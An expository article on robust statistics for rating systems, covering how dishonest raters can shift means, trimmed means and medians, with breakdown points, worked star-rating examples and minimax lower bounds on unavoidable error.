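# How far dishonest raters can shift an aggregate score: limits and guarantees from robust statistics

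## What does a rating system combine, and what can dishonest raters do to it?

A rating system combines many raters' judgements of an item into one score. The raters can be people or programs. Travel sites average the stars that guests give, and Steam, a large store for PC games, shows the share of a game's reviews that are positive. Developers who compare AI models often have other language models judge the answers, then count the verdicts. Since January 2026, a blockchain protocol called ERC-8004 has let clients of AI agents leave numerical feedback on them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 150,000 of these feedback records by mid-May.

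An item's score affects how many people see it. Visitors to review sites commonly sort by score and look only at the top of the list (Garcin, Faltings and Jurca, 2009, *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*). Valve, the company that runs Steam, has warned game makers that it is less inclined to promote games scoring under 40% (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Ask More, Hear Less*). An item's owners and rivals therefore have a reason to submit ratings that do not reflect its quality. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of how estimates behave when part of the data is wrong, and its results can be used to bound how far such ratings can shift a score.

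### From many ratings to one score

Suppose each rater gives an item one number on a bounded scale, such as one to five stars. The bound limits how far one dishonest rater can shift the mean, because they can give no less than one star and no more than five. ERC-8004 has practically no bound. It accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, and its summary function returns their mean. The most-rated agent in the data of Xiong and colleagues had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single additional rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that mean to zero.

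An *aggregate* is a rule that turns a set of ratings into one score. The *mean* is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. The *median* is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the lowest ratings and the same share of the highest, then averages the rest. For the ratings 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the mean is 3.8 and the median is 4, while trimming one rating from each end gives a mean of 4.33. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) describe the mean and the median as extremes of the trimmed mean, since trimming nothing gives the mean and trimming as much as possible gives the median. The *variance* of a set of ratings is the average squared distance from their mean, so it grows as raters disagree more.

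The choice of aggregate changes results even when every rater is honest. Garcin and colleagues ranked the 100 most-reviewed hotels in each of four cities, once by mean rating and once by median. A hotel's two positions differed by about ten places on average.

Let n be the number of honest ratings and m the number of dishonest ones. The *dishonest share* is ε = m/(n+m), and the *honest share* is α = 1−ε. The *shift* is the distance between the score from all the ratings and the score from the honest ratings alone. The letter η stands for the accuracy the operator wants, such as a tenth of a star. Some authors instead use η or α for the dishonest share.

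### The adversary

Even a single rater can gain by misreporting. Garcin and colleagues describe a product with five ratings that average 4, and a sixth rater who wants the score to be 3. Reporting 3 brings the mean to 3.83, while reporting 1 brings it to 3.5, which is closer to what the rater wants. Using the median instead removes this incentive to exaggerate a sincere opinion, because lowering a rating that is already below the median doesn't change the median. It doesn't help with a rater whose preferred score is itself false.

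Dishonest raters do more damage when they act together, so the theory treats them as one *adversary*. This adversary knows how the aggregate is computed and sees every honest rating before choosing all m dishonest ones. In the standard definition, given in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the adversary inspects the honest data and replaces up to a share ε of them with arbitrary values. The aggregate is then computed from the altered set, with nothing to mark the false entries.

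Dishonest raters can realistically have these powers. Review sites publish individual ratings, and the simpler scoring rules are easy to guess. On ERC-8004, feedback is public by design, and Xiong and colleagues found groups of reviewers, funded from a common source, who reviewed many agents and reused the same scores and tags.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that hiding ratings until dishonest raters can no longer react to them adds little protection once data are plentiful. Suppose a method works against an adversary who must choose the corruption without seeing the data. If the operator collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it, the method also works against an adversary who sees everything. Their proof uses a sample that grows with the fourth power of the original size, and they show that a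 polynomial increase is unavoidable for some tasks. An item with thirty ratings will never have a sample that large, so hiding early ratings may still help for small items. A bound that assumes the adversary sees all the ratings holds whether or not they are hidden, and it also covers milder problems, such as raters who misread the scale.

### Adding ratings and replacing them

An adversary can corrupt a set of ratings either by *adding* false ratings to the honest ones, for example from newly opened accounts, or by *replacing* honest ratings with false ones. Ratings can be replaced by bribing existing raters, taking over their accounts, or getting genuine reviews deleted and writing others in their place. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces both kinds of corruption to a 1983 paper by David Donoho and Peter Huber.

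Replacing is the stronger attack, and a hotel with 100 ratings shows why. Say that the ratings average 4.5 and a rival wants to bring the mean down to 4. If the rival can only add one-star ratings, the number needed is

m ≥ n × (current mean − target) / (target − 1) = 100 × 0.5 / 3 ≈ 16.7,

so 17 will do, as Garcin and colleagues calculate. If the rival can turn five-star ratings into one-star ratings, 13 are enough. The stars add up to 450 and have to fall to 400, and each swap removes four of them.

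The comparison is clearer when the dishonest share is the same. The table below covers two hotels, each with 100 ratings, of which 20 are false one-star ratings, so ε = 0.2. Guests of the first hotel are split, with 65% giving five stars and 35% giving one (variance 3.64). Guests of the second mostly agree, with 80% giving four stars, 10% three and 10% five (variance 0.2). Under adding, the adversary adds the 20 false ratings to 80 honest ones in these proportions. Under replacing, 100 guests rate honestly in these proportions, and the adversary then changes the 20 highest ratings to ones. The trimmed mean drops the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of the ratings.

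| Hotel and aggregate | Honest ratings alone | 20 of 100 added | 20 of 100 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split guests, mean | 3.60 | 3.08 | 2.80 |
| Split guests, trimmed mean | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| Split guests, median | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Agreeing guests, mean | 4.00 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| Agreeing guests, trimmed mean | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Agreeing guests, median | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Replacing does more harm than adding in every row except the last, where neither attack moves the median. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, explain the difference by which honest ratings go missing. Adding is like losing 20 honest ratings at random, while replacing lets the adversary read the ratings and choose which 20 to remove. At the split hotel, adding lowers the mean by ε times the distance from the honest mean to the bottom of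 the scale, or 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52. Replacing lowers it by ε times the full width of the scale, or 0.2 × 4 = 0.80. The median falls much further, because 20 swaps turn a majority of 65 to 35 into a minority of 45 to 55.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that an adversary who can replace data points can also imitate one who only adds or only removes them. A bound that holds against replacing therefore covers adding, but a bound for adding does not cover an attacker who can remove genuine reviews.

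The table also shows that a robust aggregate can shift more than the mean. At the first hotel, replacing ratings shifts the trimmed mean by 1.33 stars and the mean by only 0.80. At the second hotel, the median does not move and the trimmed mean moves much less than the mean, as expected of robust aggregates. The aggregates and the attack are the same at both hotels, so the difference comes from the honest guests' ratings.

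### Close to what?

A guarantee that a score stays "close" needs a reference point. This could be the honest raters' own aggregate, the mean of the population those raters come from, or the item's true quality, and people often confuse the three.

The honest raters' aggregate is the score the site would show if nobody had lied. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, use this reference point and ask how far an estimate can move from its value on the original data when someone alters at most m observations. For a large class of estimators, they give formulas that need only the data and the rule, with no theory of where the ratings came from. A score can stay close to the reference point and still be useless. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), which deals with the crowd-sourced fact-checks on the platform X, gives the example of a rule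 that assigns every note the same score, which carries no information even though manipulation cannot change it.

The population mean is the average over everyone who might have left an honest rating, and the actual honest raters are a sample of that group. Most of the theory is about estimating this mean, including the results in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024). A score can differ from it because some ratings are dishonest or because of chance in who happened to rate. With n independent honest raters, chance shifts the mean by roughly the standard deviation divided by √n. For 100 honest ratings, that is about 0.19 stars at the split hotel and 0.04 at the other.

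The choice of aggregate can also make the displayed score differ from the population mean, even without an attack. Guests of the split hotel have a population mean of 3.6 and a median of 5, so a site that shows the median is 1.4 stars away from the mean. This is why Kamath states the guarantee for the median under the assumption that honest data follow a bell curve, where the median and mean coincide, but star ratings are often far from bell-shaped.

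Most readers of a score care about true quality, but honest ratings can miss it systematically when some customers are less likely to post than others. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) considers a scale with only the values 1 and 2, where half of all customers hold each opinion. Every unhappy customer posts, but a happy one posts only with probability q. As ratings accumulate, their mean approaches (1+2q)/(1+q). With q = 0.2 that is 1.17, although the average opinion of all customers is 1.5, and collecting more ratings does not remove the gap. Robust statistics protects the average of honest posted ratings from dishonest raters, but that average may differ from the average opinion of all customers. The paper also constructs better aggregates for this problem, but they require a known lower limit on how often people respond.

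In October 2019, Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen and colleagues compared reviews written just above and just below that threshold, before and after the change, in 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, review counts just above the threshold were 4.25 times those just below, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold had grown by 6.6 percentage points. Ratings can therefore shift without any dishonest reviews. Raters also see the current average before adding their own rating. In the model in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (2025), the displayed average still converges to the true mean opinion if people's susceptibility to influence is unrelated to their opinions, but it can converge to a different value if the two are related.

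Language models used as judges can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each AI judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, those ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges, which matches the paper's figure. Their average is therefore a less reliable estimate of the population mean, and the allowance for luck has to be based on 3.5 raters instead of ten.

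These raters are all honest, and no bound from robust statistics corrects their mistakes. An aggregate that removed the effect of every dishonest rating would still reproduce any mistake the honest raters share.

### What a guarantee has to state

Whether the target is the honest aggregate or the population mean, an operator first needs to know the *breakdown point*, the share of dishonest raters an aggregate can tolerate before they can push the score anywhere. Below that limit, they can still shift the score. Twenty false ratings in a hundred lowered the mean of the hotel whose raters agreed by 0.7 stars, though it stayed well inside the scale. The operator therefore also needs to know how large the shift can be, which is usually the more pressing question for a site that ranks hotels by tenths of a star.

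Both answers depend on what the operator may assume about the honest raters. Diakonikolas and Kane use an artificial example to show that estimating a population mean always requires some assumption. In their example, measurements almost never repeat, except for one value that occurs with probability ε and is also the mean. The mean is easy to find in clean data because it is the only number that appears twice. If an adversary removes those repeated entries, the remaining data contain no information about the mean, however large the sample. The ends of a star scale limit the error, but assumptions about honest raters still matter. In the example of the two hotels, the damage from the same attack on the same aggregate depended heavily on whether the honest guests agreed. Typical assumptions limit the variance of honest ratings or the frequency of extreme ones, and stronger assumptions permit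 smaller errors.

The value of ε is also an assumption, and it is meaningful only if the operator can stop one person from rating under many names.

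## What share of dishonest raters can a mean, a trimmed mean or a median withstand?

Statisticians have measured an aggregate's resistance to false data by its breakdown point since Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel's definition applied to whole distributions, and Donoho and Huber (1983) gave a simpler one for finite sets of data. As *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) states it, an adversary may change m of N ratings to any values, and the aggregate breaks down if this can move the score arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is the smallest share m/N at which this happens.

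The definition varies slightly between papers, and *The Robustness of Estimator Composition* (Tang and Phillips, 2016) collects several versions. Some papers use the smallest share of dishonest ratings that breaks the aggregate, and others use the largest share that doesn't. The two differ by one rating. For the median of 11 ratings, they are 6/11 and 5/11, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of ratings grows.

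### From the mean to the median

If one rater changes a rating by x, the mean of N ratings moves by x/N. If x has no limit, a single rater can move the mean by any amount, so the breakdown point is 1/N. This goes to zero as N grows, and textbooks usually give it as zero. Having many ratings therefore doesn't protect the mean on an unbounded scale like ERC-8004's.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest ratings, then averages the rest. If the adversary controls at most k ratings, a false rating that survives the trimming can't lie above every honest one. If it did, the k ratings dropped from the top would also be false, making k + 1 false ratings, more than the adversary controls. The same argument works at the bottom, so the trimmed mean stays between the lowest and the highest honest rating. With k + 1 huge false ratings, the rule drops only k of them, and the remaining one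 can raise the score without limit. The breakdown point is therefore (k + 1)/N, which for large N is the share cut from each end. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) gives the same value.

The median is a trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible. Tang and Phillips take 11 numbers between 0 and 1 with a median of 0.55. If an adversary moves five of them far away, the median is still one of the six original numbers that remain. If the adversary moves a sixth, the median can be one of the moved numbers. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's general breakdown point as (N+1)/2, rounded down, divided by N, which approaches one half as N grows.

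Each of these aggregates has the same breakdown point whether the adversary adds ratings or replaces them, because which honest ratings the adversary replaces doesn't matter when the false ones can be infinitely large.

A site could also show a percentile other than the median. Tang and Phillips point out that an adversary with a quarter of the ratings can drag the 25th percentile down without limit, but needs three quarters to push it above the highest honest rating. A site that worries more about owners praising themselves than about rivals smearing each other might accept the weaker protection against false low ratings.

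Aggregating in stages lowers the breakdown point. If a site takes the median of each month's ratings and then shows the median of nine monthly figures, with nine ratings a month, the adversary needs five ratings in each of five months. That is 25 of 81 ratings, or 31%, although each stage alone withstands almost half. Tang and Phillips prove that, under mild conditions, the breakdown point of two stages is the product of their separate breakdown points. Here that product approaches 1/4 as the numbers of months and ratings per month grow, and a third median stage would lower it to 1/8.

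The median has a high breakdown point, but it is less precise than the mean when honest ratings follow a bell curve. The formula in Loh's notes implies that it then needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many ratings for the same accuracy. *M-estimators* can reduce this loss of precision. In the simplest kind, each rating pulls the score towards itself with a force that grows with distance up to a fixed cap, and the score settles where the pulls balance. If the score rose far above all honest ratings, every honest rating would pull it back at full strength, and a dishonest minority under the same cap couldn't hold it there. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove that such rules have the same breakdown point as the median.

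### Why one half is the ceiling

Apart from rounding, no translation equivariant rule can have a breakdown point above one half. A rule is translation equivariant if adding c to every rating adds c to the score, as it does for the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. Oja (2005) gives a short proof in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

Suppose an even number of ratings has score T. Let T₁ be the score after half of them are raised by c, and T₂ the score if the other half are lowered by c instead. Every rating in the first altered set is c higher than its counterpart in the second. Adding c to every rating adds c to a mean, trimmed mean or median, so T₁ − T₂ = c, and at least one of the two scores is c/2 or more away from T. Since the adversary can make c as large as they like, altering half of the ratings can move the score arbitrarily far under any rule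 with this property.

Davies and Gather illustrate the problem with three numbers, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, plus the same three numbers each increased by a large amount λ. No calculation on these six values can show which group is the original. They then change one of the copied values by 0.01. Some rules that shift by the same amount as the data, though artificial, can withstand this inexact copy, while the median still fails. Rousseeuw (2005) replies that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so a single arrangement that makes a rule fail is enough to establish it. This reasoning suits rating systems, because an adversary who sees the honest ratings can copy their pattern exactly. Rousseeuw also traces the bound for location estimates to Donoho's 1982 work.

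Davies and Gather (2007) extend the argument from averages to other statistics, including the measures of spread that a site needs if it deletes outliers before averaging. A common choice is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the ratings from their own median. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 values, five of them equal to 1.3, whose median absolute deviation is 0.2. Changing one of the other six values to 1.3 brings it to zero, and a filter that deleted everything more than three such deviations from the median would then delete every value other than 1.3. Their theorem caps the breakdown point at 3/11 for this sample. Ties lower the cap for any measure of spread that scales with the data, and star ratings consist almost entirely of ties.

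An experiment in Davies and Gather (2005), *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows how suddenly the median fails. They draw 20 numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and try to bring the median to 100 by changing one number at a time. The only way to do this is to move one number after another about 200 units to the right. The median is still near zero after nine moves, but the tenth brings it to about 100, because it is then the average of one number near zero and one near 200.

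The ceiling of one half depends on the requirement that the score moves with the data. A site that gives every item four stars has a breakdown point of 1, since no adversary can change its scores. Davies and Gather write that they know of no one who has proved a ceiling below 1 for reasonable rules without such a requirement.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

Ratings on a five-star scale are bounded, so their mean can't become infinite. By the literal definition, the mean of star ratings therefore never breaks down, and neither does any other statistic that can take only bounded values. He (2005), also in a discussion of "Breakdown and groups", shows that this guarantees little. If any estimator's output is cut off at −n and n, where n is the number of observations, it can no longer become infinite and so has a perfect breakdown point, but one extreme observation may still push it to the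 limit. He (2005) recommends following "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition.

The definition can be adapted to bounded values in several ways, some of which rank the mean above the median. Genton and Lucas (2005), in their discussion of the paper, propose that an estimator has broken down when it no longer carries information about the honest data. If more than half of the ratings are false fives, the median has broken down, because it is 5 whatever the honest ratings are. The mean still rises and falls with the honest ratings, however few there are, so it has not broken down.

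Davies and Gather object in their rejoinder that what matters is how far an estimate ends up from the right value. Their example is a rule that always puts male life expectancy at 75. It uses no data, yet it would do German insurance companies little harm, while a rule that always gave 65 would ruin them. They show that one can instead specify which values are ruinous and ask what share of false data can force the estimate there. For a bad restaurant, let the ruinous value be a perfect five stars. An adversary can force the median there with just over half of the ratings, whatever the honest raters say. To force a trimmed mean that drops 20% at each end, the adversary needs 80% of the ratings, and the mean can't reach five stars if even one honest rater gives less. The mean is therefore the hardest of the three to force to five stars, although it has the worst breakdown point on an unbounded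 scale.

Rankings need a different definition of breakdown. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2021) defines it, for models that learn to order items, as the share of bad data that can reverse the predicted order, since a reversed order is worse than a random one.

Two quantities that don't involve infinity can be more useful to operators of rating sites. The first is the worst-case shift, the largest change in a score that a given share of dishonest raters can cause. The second is the share of dishonest raters needed to move a score across a threshold that has consequences, such as the 4.0 at which a site awards a badge.

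### How far each aggregate shifts

Suppose the adversary adds ratings that all have the value b, until they make up a share ε of the total, and let h be the mean of the honest ratings. The new mean is (1−ε)h + εb, so

shift of the mean = ε(b − h).

The adversary raises the mean most by setting b to the top of the scale. The shift can't exceed ε times the width of the scale, whatever scores the honest raters give. With ε = 0.2 on a five-star scale, the limit is 0.8 stars. Raising the mean to a threshold t requires a share ε = (t − h)/(b − h) of dishonest raters.

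For the median, what counts is the position of the false ratings in the sorted list. If they are all at the top, the middle of the list lies (n+m)/2 places from the bottom, and the ratings up to that point are all honest. Since n = (1−ε)(n+m), those (n+m)/2 ratings are a share 1/(2(1−ε)) of the honest ones. So

new median = the honest quantile at 1/(2(1−ε)).

With ε = 0.2, false ratings at the top move the median to the 62.5% quantile of the honest ratings, the value that 62.5% of them do not exceed. False ratings at the bottom move it to the 37.5% quantile. At ε = 1/2 the formula gives 100%, so the median is the highest honest rating.

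Because the formula doesn't contain b, a false rating of a million shifts the median no more than one just above the honest ratings. The shift does depend on how the honest ratings are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, as in Loh's notes, dishonest shares of 10%, 20% and 40% shift the median by 0.14, 0.32 and 0.97 standard deviations. Loh also proves that, when the honest ratings have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any rule whose result rises by the same constant added to every rating.

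The trimmed mean lies in between. Let β be the share it drops at each end. Without an attack it averages the honest ratings between the β and 1−β quantiles. If the adversary adds top ratings and ε is no larger than β, the rule drops as many ratings at the top as the adversary added, or more. What remains is the average of the honest ratings between the quantiles

β/(1−ε) and (1−β)/(1−ε).

With β = ε = 0.2, the range of honest ratings that the trimmed mean averages changes from 20–80% to 25–100%. Trimming removes all the false ratings, but it also removes the lowest quarter of the honest ratings and keeps the highest. As β approaches one half, both ends of the range approach 1/(2(1−ε)), which is the median's position among the honest ratings. If ε is larger than β, some false ratings also enter the average.

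For small ε, the median shifts by roughly ε/(2f), where f is the density of honest ratings at the median (the share of honest ratings per star close to it). Loh derives this rate from the median's *influence function*, which measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Loh also quotes a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that such straight-line estimates tend to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. If honest ratings follow a bell curve, the estimate for the median is about 13% too low at ε = 0.125 and 27% too low at ε = 0.25.

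The median shifts less than the mean when ε/(2f) < ε(b − h), that is, when f exceeds 1/(2(b − h)). On a five-star scale with an honest mean of 3, the density around the median must exceed a quarter of the raters per star. Honest ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 on a sliding scale have exactly that density. With ε = 0.2, the mean then shifts by 0.4 stars and the median by 0.5.

### Ratings that cluster and ratings that split

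A restaurant has 100 honest star ratings: 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives. The mean, the median and the 20% trimmed mean are all 3. The owner then adds 25 fives, so ε = 0.2. The mean rises to 425/125 = 3.4, which matches the formula (0.2 × 2 = 0.4). The median is still 3, because it is now the 63rd of 125 ratings in ascending order, and the 31st to 70th are all threes.

The trimmed mean drops 25 ratings at each end. At the top it drops 25 fives, as many as the owner added. At the bottom it drops all ten ones and 15 of the twos. The remaining 5 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives average 260/75 = 3.47, so the trimmed mean has shifted further than the plain mean. Dropping 25 fives offset the false ratings, but dropping the 25 lowest honest ratings raised the average more than the false fives would have.

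More trimming eventually helps. Trimming 40% at each end leaves only 20 threes and 5 fours, for a score of 3.2. Trimming 44% leaves only threes, so the score is 3. An M-estimator that stops a rating's influence from growing once it is more than one star from the estimate gives 3.42, about the same as the mean, even though its breakdown point equals that of the median.

A second restaurant has 100 honest ratings, 51 ones and 49 fives, so its median is 1 and its mean is 2.96. The owner adds three fives, which makes ε less than 3%. There are now 52 fives and 51 ones, so the median, which is the 52nd of the 103 ratings, moves from 1 to 5, the full width of the scale. The mean rises by only 0.06, to 3.02.

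The M-estimator with a one-star cap also jumps, from 1.96 to 4.02. With a two-star cap, half the width of the scale, it moves only from 2.92 to 3.04, because ratings at both ends then keep most of their influence on an estimate near the middle. Limiting the influence of distant ratings causes the jump when all the ratings are far from the centre. Regularized medians, which move the estimate towards a default score, can also reduce the jump.

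The number of false ratings a median can absorb on a star scale follows from a simple count. Let F be the share of honest ratings at or below the current median. Added top ratings leave the median where it is as long as

m ≤ n(2F − 1),

if an even number of ratings takes the lower of its two middle values. At the clustered restaurant F is 0.7, so the median absorbs 40 false fives and moves to 4 with the 41st. At the divided restaurant F is 0.51, and the median absorbs two. An adversary who can replace ratings does better. At the clustered restaurant, turning 21 of the lowest ratings into fives moves the median to 4.

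Even at the clustered restaurant, the median isn't always the safer choice. The table gives the number of false fives needed to raise each score from 3 to a threshold. The trimmed mean drops 20% of the ratings at each end, rounded down to a whole number.

| Threshold | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 6 | 7 | 41 |
| 3.5 | 34 | 27 | 41 |
| 4.0 | 100 | 60 | 41 |
| 4.5 | 300 | 130 | 81 |

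The median protects best against small shifts but worst against large ones. It doesn't change with the first 40 false ratings, then rises a whole star with the 41st. If the site awards a badge at 4.0, the owner needs 41 false ratings under the median and 100 under the mean.

An operator can use this reasoning without knowing which ratings are honest. Oja considers 2k − 1 observations of which an adversary has replaced at most s. The median then lies between the original observations in positions k − s and k + s, in sorted order. The argument also works in reverse, since restoring the honest ratings means replacing at most s of the displayed ratings. If 99 ratings are displayed and at most ten are false, the honest median lies between the 40th and the 60th displayed ratings. If both of these are fours, the displayed and honest medians are both four. If the 40th is a one and the 60th a five,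 the operator can't trust the displayed median, even if nobody has attacked the item.

The median resists false ratings only where honest ratings are dense around it. Where they are sparse, a few false ratings can move it a long way, and its breakdown point of one half does not measure this. The mean has a breakdown point of zero on an unbounded scale, but on a star scale it can never shift by more than ε, the share of dishonest raters, times the width of the scale.

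### Fake reviews of real hotels

Garcin and colleagues also used their hotel rankings to test how many fake reviews it takes to change a hotel's rank. They had collected reviews of hotels in four cities from a travel site in July 2007. Sydney had the fewest reviews (3,629) and New York the most (29,123); the other two cities were Boston and Las Vegas. They ranked the hotels by the mean, the median, the mode (the most frequent rating) and a weighted mean in which the newest reviews count up to about ten times as much as the oldest. For each hotel, they then added five-star ratings until its rank changed. The table gives the average number needed.

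| City | Weighted mean | Mean | Mode | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.9 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Las Vegas | 2.2 | 5.1 | 23.9 | 40.6 |
| New York | 2.2 | 8.0 | 22.3 | 22.6 |
| Sydney | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Averaged over the four cities, it took about 2 fake reviews to change a rank under the weighted mean, 5 under the mean, 15 under the mode and 19 under the median. The weighted mean was the easiest to shift because it favours recent reviews, and fakes start with the greatest weight because they are the newest when they arrive. Their influence depends on their share of the total weight, so a site that favours recent reviews to keep its scores current makes each fake more effective.

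Garcin and colleagues conclude that the median or the mode is probably better than the mean. Besides robustness, they measured how often a hotel's rank was more than two places from its final rank as reviews came in. This happened least often with the median in Boston and Sydney, the mode in New York, and the weighted mean in Las Vegas. They credit the economist Hervé Moulin with proving that the median removes the incentive to exaggerate.

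The paper's case for the median's robustness is weaker than the table suggests. It claims that changing the median of a hotel with 100 ratings takes at least 101 malicious ones. That many are needed to push the median beyond every honest rating, which is what the breakdown point measures, but a star scale stops at five. Moving the median within the scale takes 101 top ratings only if all 100 guests gave the same rating below five stars, so that F = 1. At the divided restaurant, three are enough. The same claim about the mode fails there too, because three false fives make 5 the most frequent rating.

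The numbers in the table may partly reflect the gaps between hotels' review counts, as well as the resistance of the median. Star ratings allow only five medians, so many hotels in a list of 100 must be tied, and Garcin and colleagues break ties by the number of reviews. If more reviews mean a higher place, as in a later paper by the same group, a hotel can climb just by collecting fakes, without any change in its median. This would help to explain why it took 40.6 fakes with the median in Las Vegas, where hotels had about 280 reviews each, and 3.6 in Sydney, where they had about 36.

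The researchers also counted only the fakes needed to change a hotel's rank, whether it gained one place or fifty. A few fakes typically move a hotel past its nearest neighbours under the mean, whereas under the median, the rating that tips a hotel from four stars to five moves it past every hotel with a median of four. Counting this way makes the median look good because it leaves out the size of the jump. A fairer test would measure how many places each hotel gained per fake review.

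The later paper, *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2009), tests the same aggregates in a film recommender that predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of the 20 people with the most similar taste. The data were 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The researchers added 144 fake profiles, each a set of ratings written to push a chosen film, and counted how often that film was then recommended. The attack was less successful against the median than against the mean, especially when the list of recommendations was short. The mode did best when ties went to the film with more ratings, but poorly under a different rule for ties. When the recommender instead combined a person's own ratings of similar films, the choice of aggregate made no noticeable difference to the attack, which the researchers attributed to a scarcity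 of outliers among one person's ratings.

The median's predictions missed people's actual ratings by 0.63 stars on average, compared with 0.58 for the mean. The researchers consider this a poor measure of how useful the recommendations are. The median did much better on their preferred test, which checks whether people's favourite films appear in the list. An operator who publishes the predicted ratings would still notice the lower accuracy.

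He asks in his discussion whether there are good reasons to aim for the highest possible breakdown point and answers, "Usually not." Other qualities matter too, and the two restaurants show which ones are important for a rating site. For hotels whose guests mostly agree, a moderate number of fake ratings will not move the median. For a restaurant, film or political book that divides its audience, the mean is safer, because if 3% of raters are dishonest, they can shift it by at most 0.12 stars on a five-star scale.

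## What shift can no aggregate prevent?

There is a limit to how much any aggregation rule can reduce the shift, because an adversary can sometimes make two different groups of honest raters look exactly alike. Within that limit, the choice of rule matters. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median shift by different amounts under the same attack, and a better rule might shift less than all three.

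Suppose a restaurant has 100 ratings, 50 fives and 50 ones, and the operator knows that ten of them are false but not which ten. If all ten are fives, the honest raters gave 40 fives and 50 ones, with a mean of 2.78. If all ten are ones, the honest raters gave 50 fives and 40 ones, with a mean of 3.22. Nothing in the ratings favours either explanation. A score of 3 is wrong by 0.22 stars in both cases, and any other score is wrong by more than that in one of them.

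### The general argument

The same reasoning works for any two populations of honest raters that are similar enough. The usual measure of similarity is the *total variation distance*, which *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same set of values. In the example, 4/9 of the honest raters give five stars in one case and 5/9 in the other, so the distance is 1/9.

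Suppose two honest populations have means μ₁ and μ₂, and the total variation distance between them is D. The adversary adds false ratings until they make up a share ε of the total.

1. For each possible rating, take the larger of the shares that the two populations give it. These larger shares add up to 1 + D.
2. Facing the first population, the adversary adds false ratings wherever the second population has more, until every rating has the larger share. Facing the second population, the adversary does the same in reverse. Honest ratings are only 1−ε of the total, so either job takes false ratings amounting to (1−ε)D of the total.
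3. The adversary has enough false ratings if (1−ε)D ≤ ε, which means D ≤ ε/(1−ε). Any left over can all be fives in both cases. The displayed ratings then follow the same distribution whichever population is the real one.
4. A rule that sees the same ratings gives the same score T. Since |T − μ₁| + |T − μ₂| is at least |μ₁ − μ₂|, the score misses one of the two means by at least half the gap between them.

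This limit holds even when chance determines who rates. Every set of ratings produces an error of at least half the gap in one of the two cases, so for one of the populations, an error that large has a probability of at least one half.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), also by Chen, Gao and Ren, proves this as a general theorem. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable error is at least the ordinary sampling error or the largest gap between two populations within ε/(1−ε) of each other, whichever is larger. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) states the limit with half the gap, as in step 4.

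For a single score, an error of at most half the largest gap is also achievable with an unlimited number of ratings. Any two honest populations that could explain the same displayed ratings are within ε/(1−ε) of each other. An operator could in principle list every honest mean that fits the data and choose the midpoint of their range, which would be off by at most half the largest gap.

This requires a value for ε, which the operator can't get from the ratings. Chen, Gao and Ren note that the dishonest share can't be estimated when false ratings may take any form. The restaurant's 50 fives and 50 ones might also all be honest.

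An adversary who replaces ratings can hide larger differences between populations than one who only adds them. By changing a share ε of the ratings, the adversary can turn either of two populations up to 2ε apart into the one halfway between them. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) therefore uses the distance 2ε in its error bound. For ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.2, compared with 0.11 when the adversary can only add ratings.

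### A bounded scale and no other assumption

On a scale with a top and a bottom, the gap between means is largest when the two populations give only the lowest and the highest rating, as at the restaurant. If they differ by D in their share of top ratings, their means differ by D times the width of the scale. With D = ε/(1−ε), the unavoidable error is

ε / (2(1−ε)) × the width of the scale.

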